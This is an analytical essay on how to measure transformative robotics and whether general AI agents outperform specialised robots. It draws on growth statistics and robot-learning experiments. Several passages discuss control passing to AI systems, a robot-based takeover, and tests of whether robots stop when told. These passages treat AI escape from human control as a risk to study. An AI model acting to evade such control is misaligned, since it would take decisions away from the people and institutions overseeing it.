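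A test based on yearly contributions has the opposite fault. Suppose a technology counts as transformative if it adds as much to annual productivity growth as steam did from 1850 to 1910. The industrial robots in factories by 2007 would pass on the original estimate and fail on the revised one, though even then they would beat steam in 1830–50, when the railways were being built. Few people would say that the world went through a second Industrial Revolution between 1993 and 2007, so it is more reasonable to conclude that steam's direct contribution to productivity is a poor summary of why the Industrial Revolution mattered. Crafts himself thought it "surely misconceived" to base an account of nineteenth-century growth mainly on steam.

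### Level, rate, duration and irreversibility

A contribution of $c$ a year that lasts for $T$ years raises productivity by a total of

$$G = (1+c)^T - 1$$

Applying this to the published estimates shows differences between technologies that look alike from year to year. The row for computers uses US figures that Crafts reports for comparison, which cover only nonfarm businesses.

| Technology | Years | Average contribution (points a year) | Total gain |
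|---|---|---|---|
| Steam in Britain | 1850–1910 | 0.34 | 23% |
| Industrial robots, Graetz and Michaels | 1993–2007 | 0.36 | 5% |
| Industrial robots, Bekhtiar and colleagues | 1993–2007 | 0.25 | 3.5% |
| Computers and communications in the US | 1974–2001 | 0.95 | 30% |

Steam and robots produced about the same yearly gain, but steam's gains lasted more than four times as long. To match steam's total gain, robots would have to continue at 0.36 points a year for 57 years, or at 0.25 points for 82 years. Computers exceed steam on both measures, so neither measure supports calling steam transformative but not computers.

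The rate also matters because it determines how much time people have to adjust. An economy that jumps 30% ahead of its trend in one year ends up as far ahead as one that grows half a percentage point faster than usual for 53 years. Over 53 years, workers retire from shrinking trades and their children train for something else, but one year is too short for either. If we measured only the level, the two cases would look equal, and if we measured only the rate, we would miss the slow one.

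A forecaster can combine level and duration by asking when output will reach twice what the earlier trend would have produced. If world output has been growing by 3.5% a year, it would reach that point in about three years at 30% growth and in about 29 years at 6%. Britain also meets this test, since its output was double its pre-1780 trend of 0.6% a year by about 1839. Industrial robots, computers and steam taken alone do not come close to doubling output relative to trend. The test sorts the historical cases roughly as most people would, and it requires the forecaster to give a date. However, twenty years is a short period from which to draw a trend. Nearly half of British growth from 1780 to 1831 also came from a larger workforce, so a version of the test that used output per person would be harder to pass.

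None of these measures captures irreversibility. Electric motors and diesel engines later replaced nearly all steam engines, but people could not undo their dependence on far more power than wind, water and muscle could supply. In 1830 steam provided 47% of the power in British industry, and giving it up would have been painful but possible. By 1907 it provided 98%, and water and wind together could have run less than a fiftieth of the machinery. Dependence also grew before productivity did. Over the three decades in which steam went from a fifth of the country's power to nearly half, it added only 0.02 percentage points a year to productivity growth.

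### The case for GDP

GDP has several advantages as a standard for forecasts. It covers the whole economy, so a spectacular robot that replaces little work has little effect on it. It depends on what people buy, so a laboratory demonstration adds almost nothing. Long records exist for many countries, and the agencies that compile them have no stake in AI. It should be possible to settle a bet on whether world output will grow by 30% in a year before 2040. And if robots took over most physical work and people used the savings to make other things, output would very likely rise a good deal.

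A serious objection concerns prices. To calculate real growth, statisticians weight the growth in the quantity of each product by its share of spending:

$$g_{GDP} \approx \sum_i s_i\, g_i$$

Here $s_i$ is product $i$'s share of spending and $g_i$ is the growth in the amount people buy. Suppose cleaning makes up 2% of spending, robots cut its price by 90%, and people respond by having twice as much done. Cleaning's share of spending falls to about 0.4%. The doubling adds 2% to output at the old prices and 0.2% at the new ones. The average of the two, the usual compromise, is about 1.1%. If people double the amount again, the most it can add is 0.4%. The better robots get at a task, the less any further improvement adds to measured output. The economist Tom Cunningham, in 2025 notes, and Damon Binder, who has modelled growth in a robot economy, both raise collapsing prices as a problem with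 measuring AI's effects by GDP.

A defender of GDP can reply that the small weight is correct, and this is a good reply for things people soon have enough of. A household that can have its floors cleaned a hundred times a day is not a hundred times better off, and the low price reflects how little it would pay for one more cleaning. Spending moves to whatever is still scarce, such as land or a nurse's time, and if those don't become more plentiful, perhaps life has not changed so much. The reply works less well where a price collapse lets people buy something they previously went without. A disabled man who could never afford help with dressing, and now has it every morning for a few cents, has gained something that the price of one more hour of help hardly reflects.

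Prices are also hard to interpret when the product improves. American statisticians adjusted computer prices for rising computing power, while British statisticians kept to traditional methods. According to Crafts, the American method showed prices falling faster by 7.3% a year in 1979–89 and by 8.8% a year in 1989–94. He estimated that this raised the measured contribution of computers to US productivity growth by nearly 0.2 percentage points a year in total. The choice of method therefore added more than half of what steam contributed in its best decades. Adjusting for quality would be even harder with a robot that learns to cook through a software update after its owner has paid for it.

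Some benefits have no price. Suppose a couple each spend an hour a day on housework, then lease a robot that does all of it for $2,000 a year. They gain 730 hours a year. If they value their time at $15 an hour, the robot is worth nearly $11,000 a year to them, but only the lease appears in GDP. If they had been paying a cleaner $4,000 a year and now stop, their recorded spending on housework falls by half. GDP can also overstate benefits. When a business replaces its night guards with robots because thieves have started using robots too, GDP may rise even though nobody is safer.

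These problems make GDP likely to understate what robots do in homes, and probably in care. They matter less if growth is very fast. Growth of 30% a year would be obvious however statisticians treated the price of computers, and if robots built houses, roads and power stations many times faster, GDP would include the extra output because people pay for those goods. The greater risk is taking ordinary GDP growth as proof that nothing important has happened.

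### Could the decisive moment come before growth does?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the scenario *AI 2027*, made a more basic objection in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He wanted AI forecasts to show how long people have left to reduce AI's risks, so the date that mattered to him was the point of no return, after which people can no longer do much about the outcome. He argued that this point could arrive before world output accelerates, in which case a forecaster who watched GDP would think there was plenty of time left after it had run out.

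A company could keep its best AI systems for its own research and sell nothing they produce. A government could use AI to break into its rivals' computers or to persuade voters, neither of which needs a large budget. Control over AI could pass to a small group, or to AI systems themselves, while the rest of the economy went on much as before. Official economic figures would also lag behind any change, because agencies publish them months later and then revise them.

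Kokotajlo was arguing partly against the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who in 2018 had used output to describe how fast the change would be. In Christiano's "slow takeoff", world output doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles in a single year. He thought this likely because slightly weaker systems would come before the most powerful ones and would already be making money. If he is right, GDP would grow unusually fast for several years before the most powerful systems arrived, which would give people clear warning.

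Whether Christiano or Kokotajlo is right depends on how long useful technology takes to spread to the rest of the economy. Christiano's argument holds only if that delay is short compared with the time between one generation of AI and the next. Steam took 80 years to spread and electricity took 40. Even if robots take ten, AI research could advance a lot in that time. Kokotajlo seems to have the better case on this point, at least for software.

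His argument is weaker for robots. A takeover that relied on physical force or on control of industry would need a great many machines, and someone would have to build, ship and power them, so outsiders could count them. The machines still might not be noticeable in GDP. A million robots at $20,000 each would cost $20 billion, less than 0.02% of a world economy of well over $100 trillion. Early evidence would therefore probably appear in factory shipments rather than in the growth rate.

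It may also be hard to tell whether the point of no return has passed. Two forecasters can settle a bet about output, but they might argue for years over whether a country could still have changed course in 2031. Kokotajlo's objection is best taken as a reason to stop using GDP as an early warning. It does little to weaken the case for using GDP to measure economic transformation after it has happened.

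### Physical output and energy use

An alternative to GDP is physical output, such as the amount of steel, homes, ships and machine tools an economy makes. Its growth would be visible even if prices collapsed. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a possible acceleration in three stages: AI directs human workers, then robots replace them in fully autonomous factories, and finally nanotechnology takes over. Physical output would rise even in the first stage, while people still did the manual work, so measuring it would reveal an acceleration that a count of robots would miss.

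A measure of physical output would miss most services and many improvements in quality. In the 1880s British shipbuilders began using cheap, strong steel that made hulls lighter, which helped steamships displace sailing ships. Measured by weight, these better ships counted as less output. There is also no natural way to add homes to tonnes of steel. Weighting each by its price would make this possible, but it would bring back the problem that physical measures were supposed to avoid. Physical measures work best separately, for questions about particular things, such as how much copper to mine, how much land to zone for factories, or whether a rival could outbuild one's navy.

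Energy has the advantage of a single unit, and the historical record suggests that it reflects industrial change more strongly than GDP does. Installed steam, water and wind power in Britain grew about 116-fold, from 85,000 horsepower in 1760 to 9.8 million in 1907, while compounding the growth rates that Crafts reports implies that GDP grew about 14-fold. Even so, power grew by an average of only 3.3% a year, and by 4.8% a year when it grew faster, from 1830 to 1870. A threshold of 30% a year would therefore have excluded the Industrial Revolution on this measure too.

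Energy use is hard to conceal, since power stations and large factories give off heat and need transmission lines. But it is a poor guide to how much work machines do. Steam engines burned 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour before Watt but only 2 pounds by the early twentieth century, so the growth in coal consumption understated the growth in the work they did. Robots that learned to do the same job with lighter arms and smaller computers would likewise use less energy without doing less work. Electricity use could also surge because of data centres that control no robots. These problems hardly matter to a government deciding where to build power lines or how to limit emissions, because it needs to know energy use itself, but someone judging how far automation has gone would also need to know what the energy was used for.

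### Robot doubling time

For anyone who worries or hopes that robots will build more robots, the natural measure to watch is the time it takes the number of working robots to double. While people do all the assembly, growth in the number of robots depends on how many workers and how much money go into it. Once robots do most of that work, each addition to the stock can speed up the next, and the doubling time should begin to fall. Production figures would show this well before there were enough robots to affect GDP.

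A short doubling time means little when the numbers are small. A start-up can go from 1,000 humanoids to 2,000 in three months just by opening a production line. If a stock of 10,000 doubled every year, it would take nine years to pass the 5 million industrial robots that the world had in 2025. Doubling time also doesn't measure skill. It counts a bolted-down welding arm the same as a machine that can run a kitchen, and it would not change if a software update made the first kind of robot about as capable as the second.

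A more revealing version would track the human labour that goes into each new robot, including the labour in its motors, chips and metals. A factory that halves its doubling time by hiring twice as many people can't keep doing so for long, because the supply of people will run out. That supply is starting to limit growth less if the factory halves its doubling time while its suppliers and its own assembly lines employ fewer and fewer people per robot. Regulators who wanted to act before such growth became hard to stop, for instance by licensing fully automated robot factories, would do better to watch this measure than GDP, though it would be of little use to a minister planning pensions.

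### The share of paid work

For pensions, taxes and retraining, the natural measure is how much paid work machines have taken over. A payroll tax loses revenue only when employers actually replace people, so the share of tasks that robots *could* do is less relevant, though easier to estimate. Measuring the work machines have taken over would also pick up a shift in income from workers to the owners of machines, which might not appear in GDP at all if output kept growing at its usual pace.

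Research on industrial robots shows how hard it is to measure the effects of automation. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the effects within an average commuting zone were nearly twice as large as those for the whole country, so national figures can understate the losses in places that adopt robots. Bekhtiar and colleagues reversed the estimated effect on wages by dropping four industries and controlling for the age and sex of the workforce. Economists can't easily agree on whether a few million simple robots raised or lowered pay, so they may need years to determine the effects of general-purpose robots.

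Displaced workers may also find new jobs, so the total depends on what one counts. Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish a displacement effect, in which robots take over tasks that people did, from a productivity effect, in which lower costs raise the demand for labour elsewhere. A country in which robots had taken over 60% of the tasks of 2025 could have full employment and rising wages, or it could have neither. A government could not decide from the share of work automated alone whether to pay for retraining or for a basic income, so it would also want to know the labour share and the employment rate.

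### The ability to change course

The remaining candidate, and the closest to Kokotajlo's concern, is whether people could still stop, reverse or redirect what robots are doing. This measure would detect a loss of control even if output, employment and energy use stayed the same, but it would miss many changes that most people would call transformative, including a tenfold rise in living standards that citizens could vote to slow down at any time.

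Nobody publishes a statistic for this, but parts of it are measurable. The British power figures suggest one approach, measuring how much of an essential activity could continue without the machines. For example, a port could run for a week each year with its robots switched off. If it moved 70% of its usual cargo, the country could still do without them in an emergency. If it moved 5%, and hardly anyone on the staff had ever driven a crane, giving up the robots there would no longer be practical. A government could run the same test on farms, hospitals and power-line repair, and could keep enough trained people and manual equipment to maintain some minimum level of activity without robots.

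Such drills measure how much a country depends on robots, but not whether it controls them. Rich countries depend completely on electricity, yet their citizens can still decide who owns the power stations and what fuel they burn. A country might depend on robots for its food and remain in charge of them. It might also depend on them very little and still have lost control, if a foreign company could disable its police robots or if officials no longer understood the systems they were approving. To assess control, an inspector would have to check who can change the robots' instructions, whether a court or parliament can overrule that person, and whether the robots stop when told to.

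These checks are most useful for decisions that people have to make in advance, such as whether to let robots run an electricity grid without human staff, or how many more robots to let them build without permission. They are a bad way to settle a bet about economic growth. A forecaster can check a GDP threshold years later and lose nothing by waiting, but a threshold for control is of little use unless someone tests it while people can still act on the result.

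## Does one general agent outperform a collection of specialised robots?

A general agent usually does not outperform a robot that engineers have already built specifically for the task. However, training on many tasks helps a robot learn a new one from fewer demonstrations, and general agents have begun to do a few things that specialists in the same experiments could not, though seldom reliably. The comparison matters to forecasters because none of the thresholds for output or for the share of paid work depends on how many skills each robot has. If a collection of specialised robots could do everything a general agent can, and were available just as soon, the date of the first general agent would hardly matter.

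### A service for every task

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argues for a collection of specialised systems. AI researchers build systems that perform tasks, and Drexler expected this to lead to systems that could perform nearly all the tasks people do, including AI research. He called this prospect comprehensive AI services, and he objected to imagining advanced AI as one mind pursuing its own goals.

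In his summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes a service as a system that produces a limited result for a given task, with limited resources and time. He gives the example of a translation service, which may need to know a great deal about history and engineering but delivers only a translation. If no service exists for a task, a service that develops other services can train one or assemble it from existing parts. The collection can therefore take on any task, though no single service can do them all.

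Suppose a hospital has separate robot programs for moving linen, wiping down beds and restocking cupboards. It buys new beds with rails that the wiping program can't handle. A development service produces a new wiping program, and the robots clean the new beds the next day. A visitor could not tell whether the robots were using one general network or many specialised ones.

Drexler saw no compelling value in a single agent with every capability, and thought broad abilities were best built by combining focused ones. In a summary of Drexler's work, Shah compares this to the division of labour among people, and notes that services exchange information through defined channels, so engineers can see what each service is doing even if they can't see inside it.

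The argument is harder to apply to robots than to software. A developer can test a new translation system on a million sentences in an afternoon, but to develop a bed-wiping program for a robot, somebody has to record demonstrations of the task or build a good simulation of it. Until that program is ready, the hospital has no robot for the job. A general agent that could clean an unfamiliar bed on the first morning, even clumsily, would have an advantage.

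Shah disagreed with Drexler about where this would lead. He thought networks trained on a whole task had already beaten more structured approaches in vision and language, and were beginning to do so in robotics. He expected the collection of services to come first because it needs less computing power, but he thought a single agent would outperform it at most tasks once somebody could build one.

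### Gato

In 2022 DeepMind built Gato, an early general agent. It was a single network of 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 604 tasks, that could play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a real robot arm (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022, *A Generalist Agent*).

Gato works like a language model. Reed and colleagues converted all their data into tokens, the units that a language model takes in and produces. Pieces of words became whole numbers below 32,000. Joint positions and motor commands, which vary continuously, went into 1,024 bins numbered from 32,000 upwards. Images became patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The network then learned to predict the tokens in each sequence from the ones before them, by minimising

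$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{l=1}^{L} m_l \log p_\theta(s_l \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{l-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $s_l$ for the token in position $l$. $m_l$ is 1 for text and actions and 0 for everything else, so the network learns to produce words and movements but not to predict what the camera will show next. To give Gato a task, the researchers start the sequence with a recorded demonstration. Gato then repeatedly receives an observation and outputs one action.

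For the simulated tasks, Gato learned to imitate recordings of specialist agents that were among the best available, and it mostly failed to match them. On a scale where random play counts as zero, it reached at least half the specialist's score on about 450 of the 604 tasks. It did at least as well as the average person in 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average person in 44. With the real robot arm, Gato stacked unfamiliar shapes about as well as a network trained only to stack.

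Shah said he had little interest in an agent that combined many tasks if it was worse at most of them and did not make up for this by doing something no earlier system could do. He would be interested, for example, if someone could draw an arrow on an image to show a robot what to do and the robot then did it. He thought that would probably be a new capability.

The best evidence for Gato comes from a test in which the arm had to stack a blue block on a green one. Gato's earlier robot training had shown only red on blue. Reed and colleagues recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task, which took two and three-quarter hours, and trained Gato further on them (fine-tuning). It then succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. The comparison is not quite even, because Gato also had some simulated demonstrations of the new task, but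 the gap is very large.

Broad training did not always help. Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of the training of a smaller Gato and then fine-tuned it on each. On two of them, training on all the remaining data worked best. On a navigation task, training on similar tasks was enough. On the Atari game *Boxing*, a network with no earlier training did best, perhaps because the game looks so unlike the rest of the data. *RoboCat* (2023) applied Gato's training procedure to 240 robot tasks and then fine-tuned the agent on 13 more, using 100 to 1,000 demonstrations of each. These agents could learn a new task quickly, but they still needed training on it.

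### When a single model overtakes a structured system

Shah also had a more precise view of when a single model would win. Let $R$ stand for the data, model size and computing power available, treated for simplicity as one quantity, and let $R^*(d)$ be the amount at which a single model overtakes a structured system on tasks of difficulty $d$. Shah expected $R^*$ to rise with difficulty. At any given time, single models then lead on tasks up to the difficulty $d$ at which

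$$R^*(d) = R$$

and structured systems lead on harder ones. As $R$ grows, single models take over more tasks. Meanwhile engineers find still harder tasks that only a structured system can do, so the most impressive robots at any moment may well be structured ones, even while single models keep gaining on them. Shah limited the claim to tasks like those in the training data.

O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues provide some early evidence for this view in *Open X-Embodiment* (2023). They pooled 60 datasets from 22 kinds of robot and used data from nine kinds of arm in their experiments. They started from two existing designs, RT-1 (35 million parameters) and RT-2 (a vision-language-action model, or VLA, with up to 55 billion). An "X" in a model's name means it was trained on the pooled data.

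Laboratories with little data of their own benefited. RT-1-X beat the laboratory's own method on four of five small datasets, and its average success rate was 50% higher. Where a robot already had plenty of data, the results depended on the model:

| Model | Parameters | Robot data | Google's robot | WidowX arm, Stanford | WidowX arm, Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 35 million | That robot only | 92% | 40% | 30% |
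| RT-1-X | 35 million | Pooled | 73% | 27% | 27% |
| RT-2-X | 55 billion | Pooled | 91% | 50% | 30% |

The small network got worse at each robot's tasks when it learned from all the robots, while the large one, RT-2-X, did as well or better. RT-2-X had also learned from images and text on the web, so the networks differed in more than size, but the results are roughly what Shah's view would predict.

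O'Neill and colleagues also tested Google's robot on skills that appeared only in data from a different arm, the WidowX. RT-2, trained on the Google robot's own data, succeeded 27.3% of the time. RT-2-X, a model of the same size trained on pooled data from several robots, succeeded 75.8% of the time, but only 42.8% when the researchers removed the main WidowX dataset from its training. Skills can evidently transfer from one robot body to another. The pooled data gave no advantage with unfamiliar objects and backgrounds, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X scored 61%. The experiments also did not test any robot that was missing from the training data.

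### The Toyota experiments

Robot experiments are often too small to settle questions like this. If a robot succeeds in half of $n$ trials, the 95% confidence interval extends roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}}$$

on either side of the result, which is 14 percentage points for 50 trials. Two robots with success rates of 45% and 60% might really be equally good.

In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues at the Toyota Research Institute ran a much larger comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and over 47,000 in simulation. They trained a general model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, about two-thirds of them from the Open X-Embodiment collection, and compared it with networks each trained on a single task. The people running the real-world trials didn't know which model they were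 testing. The models ran in random order, and the testers used an image overlay to put the objects back in the same places each time.

Without fine-tuning, the general model did worse than the specialists in three of eight comparisons on real robots and about equally well in the other five, all on tasks from its training. Barreiros and colleagues suspect that the model's limited understanding of language partly explains this. They later found an error in how they had prepared the training data, which may have lowered the model's scores.

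After fine-tuning on a single task, the general model beat the specialists overall. Its advantage was greatest when conditions changed. In simulation, it was clearly better on 3 of 16 familiar tasks under normal conditions and on 10 of 16 when the researchers altered the scene. It also learned difficult new tasks from less data. At setting a breakfast table, the general model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a specialist trained on all of them. It did fail occasionally, and in one simulated task, turning a cup upside down, it left the robot standing still in 89 of 200 trials.

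These results show that a specialist learns better if it starts from a general model, since a model that Toyota has fine-tuned to install bicycle rotors is a specialist again. The researchers did not include the general model without fine-tuning in their main comparison on the difficult new tasks, because they did not expect it to succeed. A company could therefore start from a general model and still end up with a collection of specialised robots, all fine-tuned from that model. This fits Drexler's picture quite well, with the general model as part of the service that develops new services.

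Later tests suggest that some VLAs depend heavily on what they saw in training. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested three of them on 30 simulated tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes a detail in standard tasks. For example, it might swap the positions of a frying pan and a moka pot, or ask for the pan on the stove instead of the pot. Two of the VLAs, OpenVLA and $\pi_0$, scored zero throughout. The third, $\pi_{0.5}$, which Physical Intelligence had taken into unfamiliar homes, succeeded about 25% of the time when objects had moved, but less than 1% when the instruction named a different object. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the new instructions and the ones in training. It suggests that the model had learned routines for particular scenes more than how to follow instructions. The result doesn't show that all VLAs have this weakness, and Physical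 Intelligence has since released $\pi_{0.7}$.

### Language models that write robot programs

Fu and colleagues were mainly interested in composed agents. They had 12 language models write programs to control a simulated robot in seven tasks, such as stacking cubes, wiping up a spill or passing an object from one arm to the other. For comparison, seven of the researchers wrote and debugged their own programs, which succeeded 88.5% of the time.

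None of the models matched those programs in a single attempt. Their success depended on the commands available to them. Success rates fell when they had no ready-made command for grasping a named object, because they then had to find the object in the image, choose a grasp and work out the joint angles, rather than only put the steps in order. Some of the generality of earlier composed agents therefore came from the engineers who had written their commands.

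The models did better when they could see the results of a program and revise it. Fu and colleagues built an agent, CaP-Agent0, that does this without additional training. In each round it generates nine candidate programs and merges them into one. A separate model describes in words what has changed in the scene. The agent also has a library of nine functions that the researchers, with a language model's help, extracted from earlier successful programs. CaP-Agent0 matched or beat the human-written programs on four of the seven tasks, although the humans' programs could not be revised during a trial. On LIBERO-PRO it succeeded about 20% of the time when objects had moved and 16% when the instruction had changed. Both rates are low, but the agent could sometimes follow the changed instruction.

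### Supervising a skilled policy

According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, the CaP-X team proposes that a coding agent handle logic and recovery while a VLA handles fine movements. Berman and colleagues at Anthropic tried something similar in the experiments that also measured how fast language models can issue commands.

Berman and colleagues connected 12 language models to various robots in four ways. A model could set forces or movements directly, write a control program in Python, give high-level commands to a trained policy, or train a new policy by trial and error. They combined most of the results into a single score, which ranged from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview. How a model was connected to the robot mattered about as much as which model was used. When the models moved a simulated arm directly,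 they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on the stove. On a subset of ten tasks, Mythos Preview's success rate rose from 6% to 32% when it could place a cursor on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was.

In Berman and colleagues' supervision test, a VLA called MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the language model could accept, change or replace it. On 40 standard tasks, every language model did far better with MolmoAct than without it, but every combination did worse than MolmoAct alone. Mythos Preview fell further below MolmoAct's solo performance than some weaker models did, because it overrode good proposals too often.

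The researchers then invented three tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Several combinations completed some of them, but only Mythos Preview solved a significant portion. Some of the older models kept accepting most of MolmoAct's proposals even as it failed. With only 36 trials per model, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but the supervisor did get the arm to do something MolmoAct could not do alone.

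Whether to add a supervisor therefore depends on how often a robot meets unfamiliar tasks. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that the VLA already knows, $c$ the percentage points of success that supervision costs on those, and $u$ the points it adds on the rest. Supervision is worthwhile if

$$(1-q)\,u > q\,c, \quad \text{or} \quad q < \frac{u}{u+c}$$

If adding the supervisor loses 10 points on familiar tasks and gains 20 on unfamiliar ones, it raises the average score when fewer than two-thirds of the tasks are familiar. A factory where the same parts arrive all day would do better with the VLA alone, while a household might be better off with the supervisor. A language model that intervened only when it could help would reduce $c$, the loss on familiar tasks, to nearly zero and make the choice easy. Newer models are closer to this, although Mythos Preview's record shows that a stronger model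 does not always defer to the VLA at the right times.

### A general model that builds specialists

Anthropic's tests with a four-legged robot blur the distinction between a general agent and a collection of specialised robots. In August 2025, two teams of employees who were not robotics experts tried to program the robot to find and fetch a beach ball, and only one team had help from Claude. At the time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the work alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

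In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone, except for a researcher who plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. Two human teams had both completed four of the tasks, one in 181 minutes with Claude's help and the other in 361 minutes without it. Opus 4.7 took an average of 9 minutes and 35 seconds. It connected to the sensors and wrote working programs for controlling the robot and detecting the ball.

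The model failed at the fetching itself. It could walk the robot behind the ball and knock it towards the starting point, but could not control where the ball went. People using a hand controller learned, with some practice, to nudge the ball back, because they could see it drifting and correct its path. Neither human team managed to write a program that did this, though a researcher with more robotics experience later succeeded.

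The programs that Opus 4.7 wrote, such as a ball detector, were narrow, but this one general model produced all of them in minutes for a robot that nobody had adapted to it. This is close to what Drexler wanted from a service that develops services. A collection of specialists is much more plausible if a general model can add to it whenever a new job turns up. So far, the model can do this for software that interprets sensors and sends simple commands. Ilie and colleagues did not ask it to create the low-level policy that keeps the robot on its feet.

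### Worse at each task, available everywhere

Isola expects that language models could spread quickly to existing robots even if they don't outperform specialised models. Engineers currently fit most robots with an onboard model made for that type of machine, which takes a separate decision and a lot of work for each type. A language model runs in the cloud on existing infrastructure and might control a car as easily as a factory arm. A robot's owner would only need software that sends out the sensor readings and accepts commands.

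Suppose dedicated systems succeed 95% of the time but exist for only ten of the 200 kinds of robot in a region. A cloud model that succeeds 60% of the time on all 200 would do worse on those ten but be the only option for the other 190. Demand for it would depend on what happens when it fails. A robot that photographs warehouse shelves can retake a failed picture, but one that carries hot soup through a nursing home can't undo a spill, so its owner might reasonably prefer to wait for a dedicated system or keep paying a person.

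Isola acknowledges that slow responses and lower reliability are still limitations, especially where safety is at stake, but suspects that developers will overcome them. He also points out that hackers might exploit the same connection. A bad update to a shared cloud model could simultaneously affect every robot that uses it, whereas if specialists have separate software, a bad update to the bed-wiping program leaves the linen robots working.

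### How to tell a bundle from a general agent

Some forecasting questions, including one on the forecasting site Metaculus, count only a "unified" system, so somebody has to judge when a set of skills amounts to one agent. Counting the skills doesn't help, since Gato had hundreds. It makes more sense to compare the agent with an ideal switchboard, a program that has access to every available specialist and always picks the best one for the job. If specialist $i$ succeeds at task $t$ with probability $s_i(t)$ and the agent succeeds with probability $g(t)$, the agent has a new ability where

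$$g(t) > \max_i s_i(t)$$

on a task that its developers did not train it to do. The switchboard should also be able to run skills in sequence. Otherwise rinsing a plate and then racking it would count as a new ability for any agent that had learned the two separately.

Gato's Atari scores fall short of this standard because specialists in the same games did better. RT-2-X is harder to judge. Google's robot gained skills that nobody had taught it, but the WidowX already had them, so they were not new to the collection. A firm that owned only Google's robot would care more that its robot had gained them. The best candidate for a new ability comes from the language models that supervised MolmoAct on three tasks it could not do alone, but this result is tentative because there were few trials.

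Transfer can be measured by changing the object, the room, the instruction or the robot's body, one at a time. The tester has to say beforehand how much extra training is allowed. Toyota's researchers expected their model to fail at the difficult new tasks without extra training, but it often beat the specialists after training on a few hundred demonstrations. A fair test would give the collection of specialised robots the same opportunity to train, since Drexler's version includes a service for developing new services. It would then compare how much time and data each side needs to get from a request to a working robot.

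An agent also has to recover when something goes wrong that nobody planned for. Suppose a task has $k$ steps, each of which succeeds with probability $s$. If the robot notices a failed step and is able to try it once more with probability $r$, its chance of finishing is

$$\left[s + (1-s)\,r\,s\right]^k$$

A robot that succeeds at each step 90% of the time and never recovers from a failure completes a ten-step task 35% of the time. If it can retry 80% of its failed steps once, with the same 90% chance of success, it completes the task 75% of the time.

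CaP-Agent0 shows some of this ability in simulation. When a wheeled robot knocked over a drinks can, the agent chose a new grasp and tried again. When the robot came too close to a radio to see it properly, the agent moved the robot to get a better view. The agent picked up the radio in 56% of trials, compared with 36% for a program written by a person. Both picked up the can in 72% of trials.

Recovery was worse in a real office. Berman and colleagues describe how Claude Opus 4.6, which was steering a four-legged robot, detected a small bin but misjudged its position and walked the robot into it. The robot's leg caught the bin and dragged it for a couple of metres until the researchers stopped the robot. Another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, sent the robot charging at a glass door that reflected its target. No model completed a loop of the corridors by vision alone. Somebody other than the developer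 should choose the disturbances for such a test and keep them secret, because picking up a fallen can doesn't show that a robot can handle unplanned events if it has practised that task.

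## Why might a robot with many skills be worth more than many robots with one?

A robot with many skills may be worth more because its owner can spread its cost over tasks too small to justify a machine of their own. It may also be able to do a person's whole job, whereas a narrow robot usually does only part of one, so the employer still has to pay a worker. A general robot can offer both advantages without outperforming a specialist at any task. These advantages probably matter least in large factories, which have had decades to arrange their work around narrow machines.

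### The cost of each new task

LANPDT's *Industrial Robot Integration*, a vendor's guide, puts the robot arm and its controller at 30–40% of the cost of a typical installation. The rest goes on grippers, fixtures that hold the parts, safety guards, programming and training. The guide's price ranges add up to roughly $110,000 to $280,000. A factory that moves its welding arm to packing keeps the arm but has to pay for much of the rest again.

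In an illustrative case, a specialised installation costs $100,000 and saves $20 for each hour of human work it replaces. To pay for itself within two years, it has to replace 2,500 hours a year, which is more than one full-time job. A general robot with the same hourly saving costs $30,000, divides its time among ten tasks and needs $1,000 of set-up for each. Each task then has to recover $4,000, including its $3,000 share of the robot's price, so the robot needs to replace only 100 hours a year of each task, or about two hours a week, to pay for itself in the same period.

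If the robot costs $P$ and does $n$ tasks, each with a set-up cost of $s$, and saves $v$ per hour, then paying for itself in $T$ years requires each task to replace

$$h = \frac{P/n + s}{vT}$$

hours a year. With only one task to do, the general robot would need 775 hours, so some of its advantage in the example comes from its lower price and not from its generality. A high price would not ruin the case, though. At $130,000, each of the ten tasks would need 350 hours. Set-up is more of a concern, because adding tasks does nothing to reduce it. At $10,000 per task the $30,000 robot needs 325 hours for each, and if teaching it a task cost as much as a specialised installation, there would be little point in buying it.

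Is $1,000 realistic? Teaching a robot a new skill can take hundreds of teleoperated demonstrations, according to an interview in Scientific American, *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a report for the research group Epoch AI, says Physical Intelligence needed under nine hours of recordings for most tasks in a set of hard household chores. At $40 an hour, nine hours of an operator's time costs $360. But the robots succeeded at those tasks only about 52% of the time, and making them reliable enough to leave alone would cost more, perhaps much more.

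A general robot is also a safer purchase when products change. If a customer cancels an order after a year, most of the $100,000 specialised installation may be of little use to its owner, whereas the owner of a general robot loses the $1,000 spent on set-up and can give the robot another task.

### Slow robots and unreliable ones

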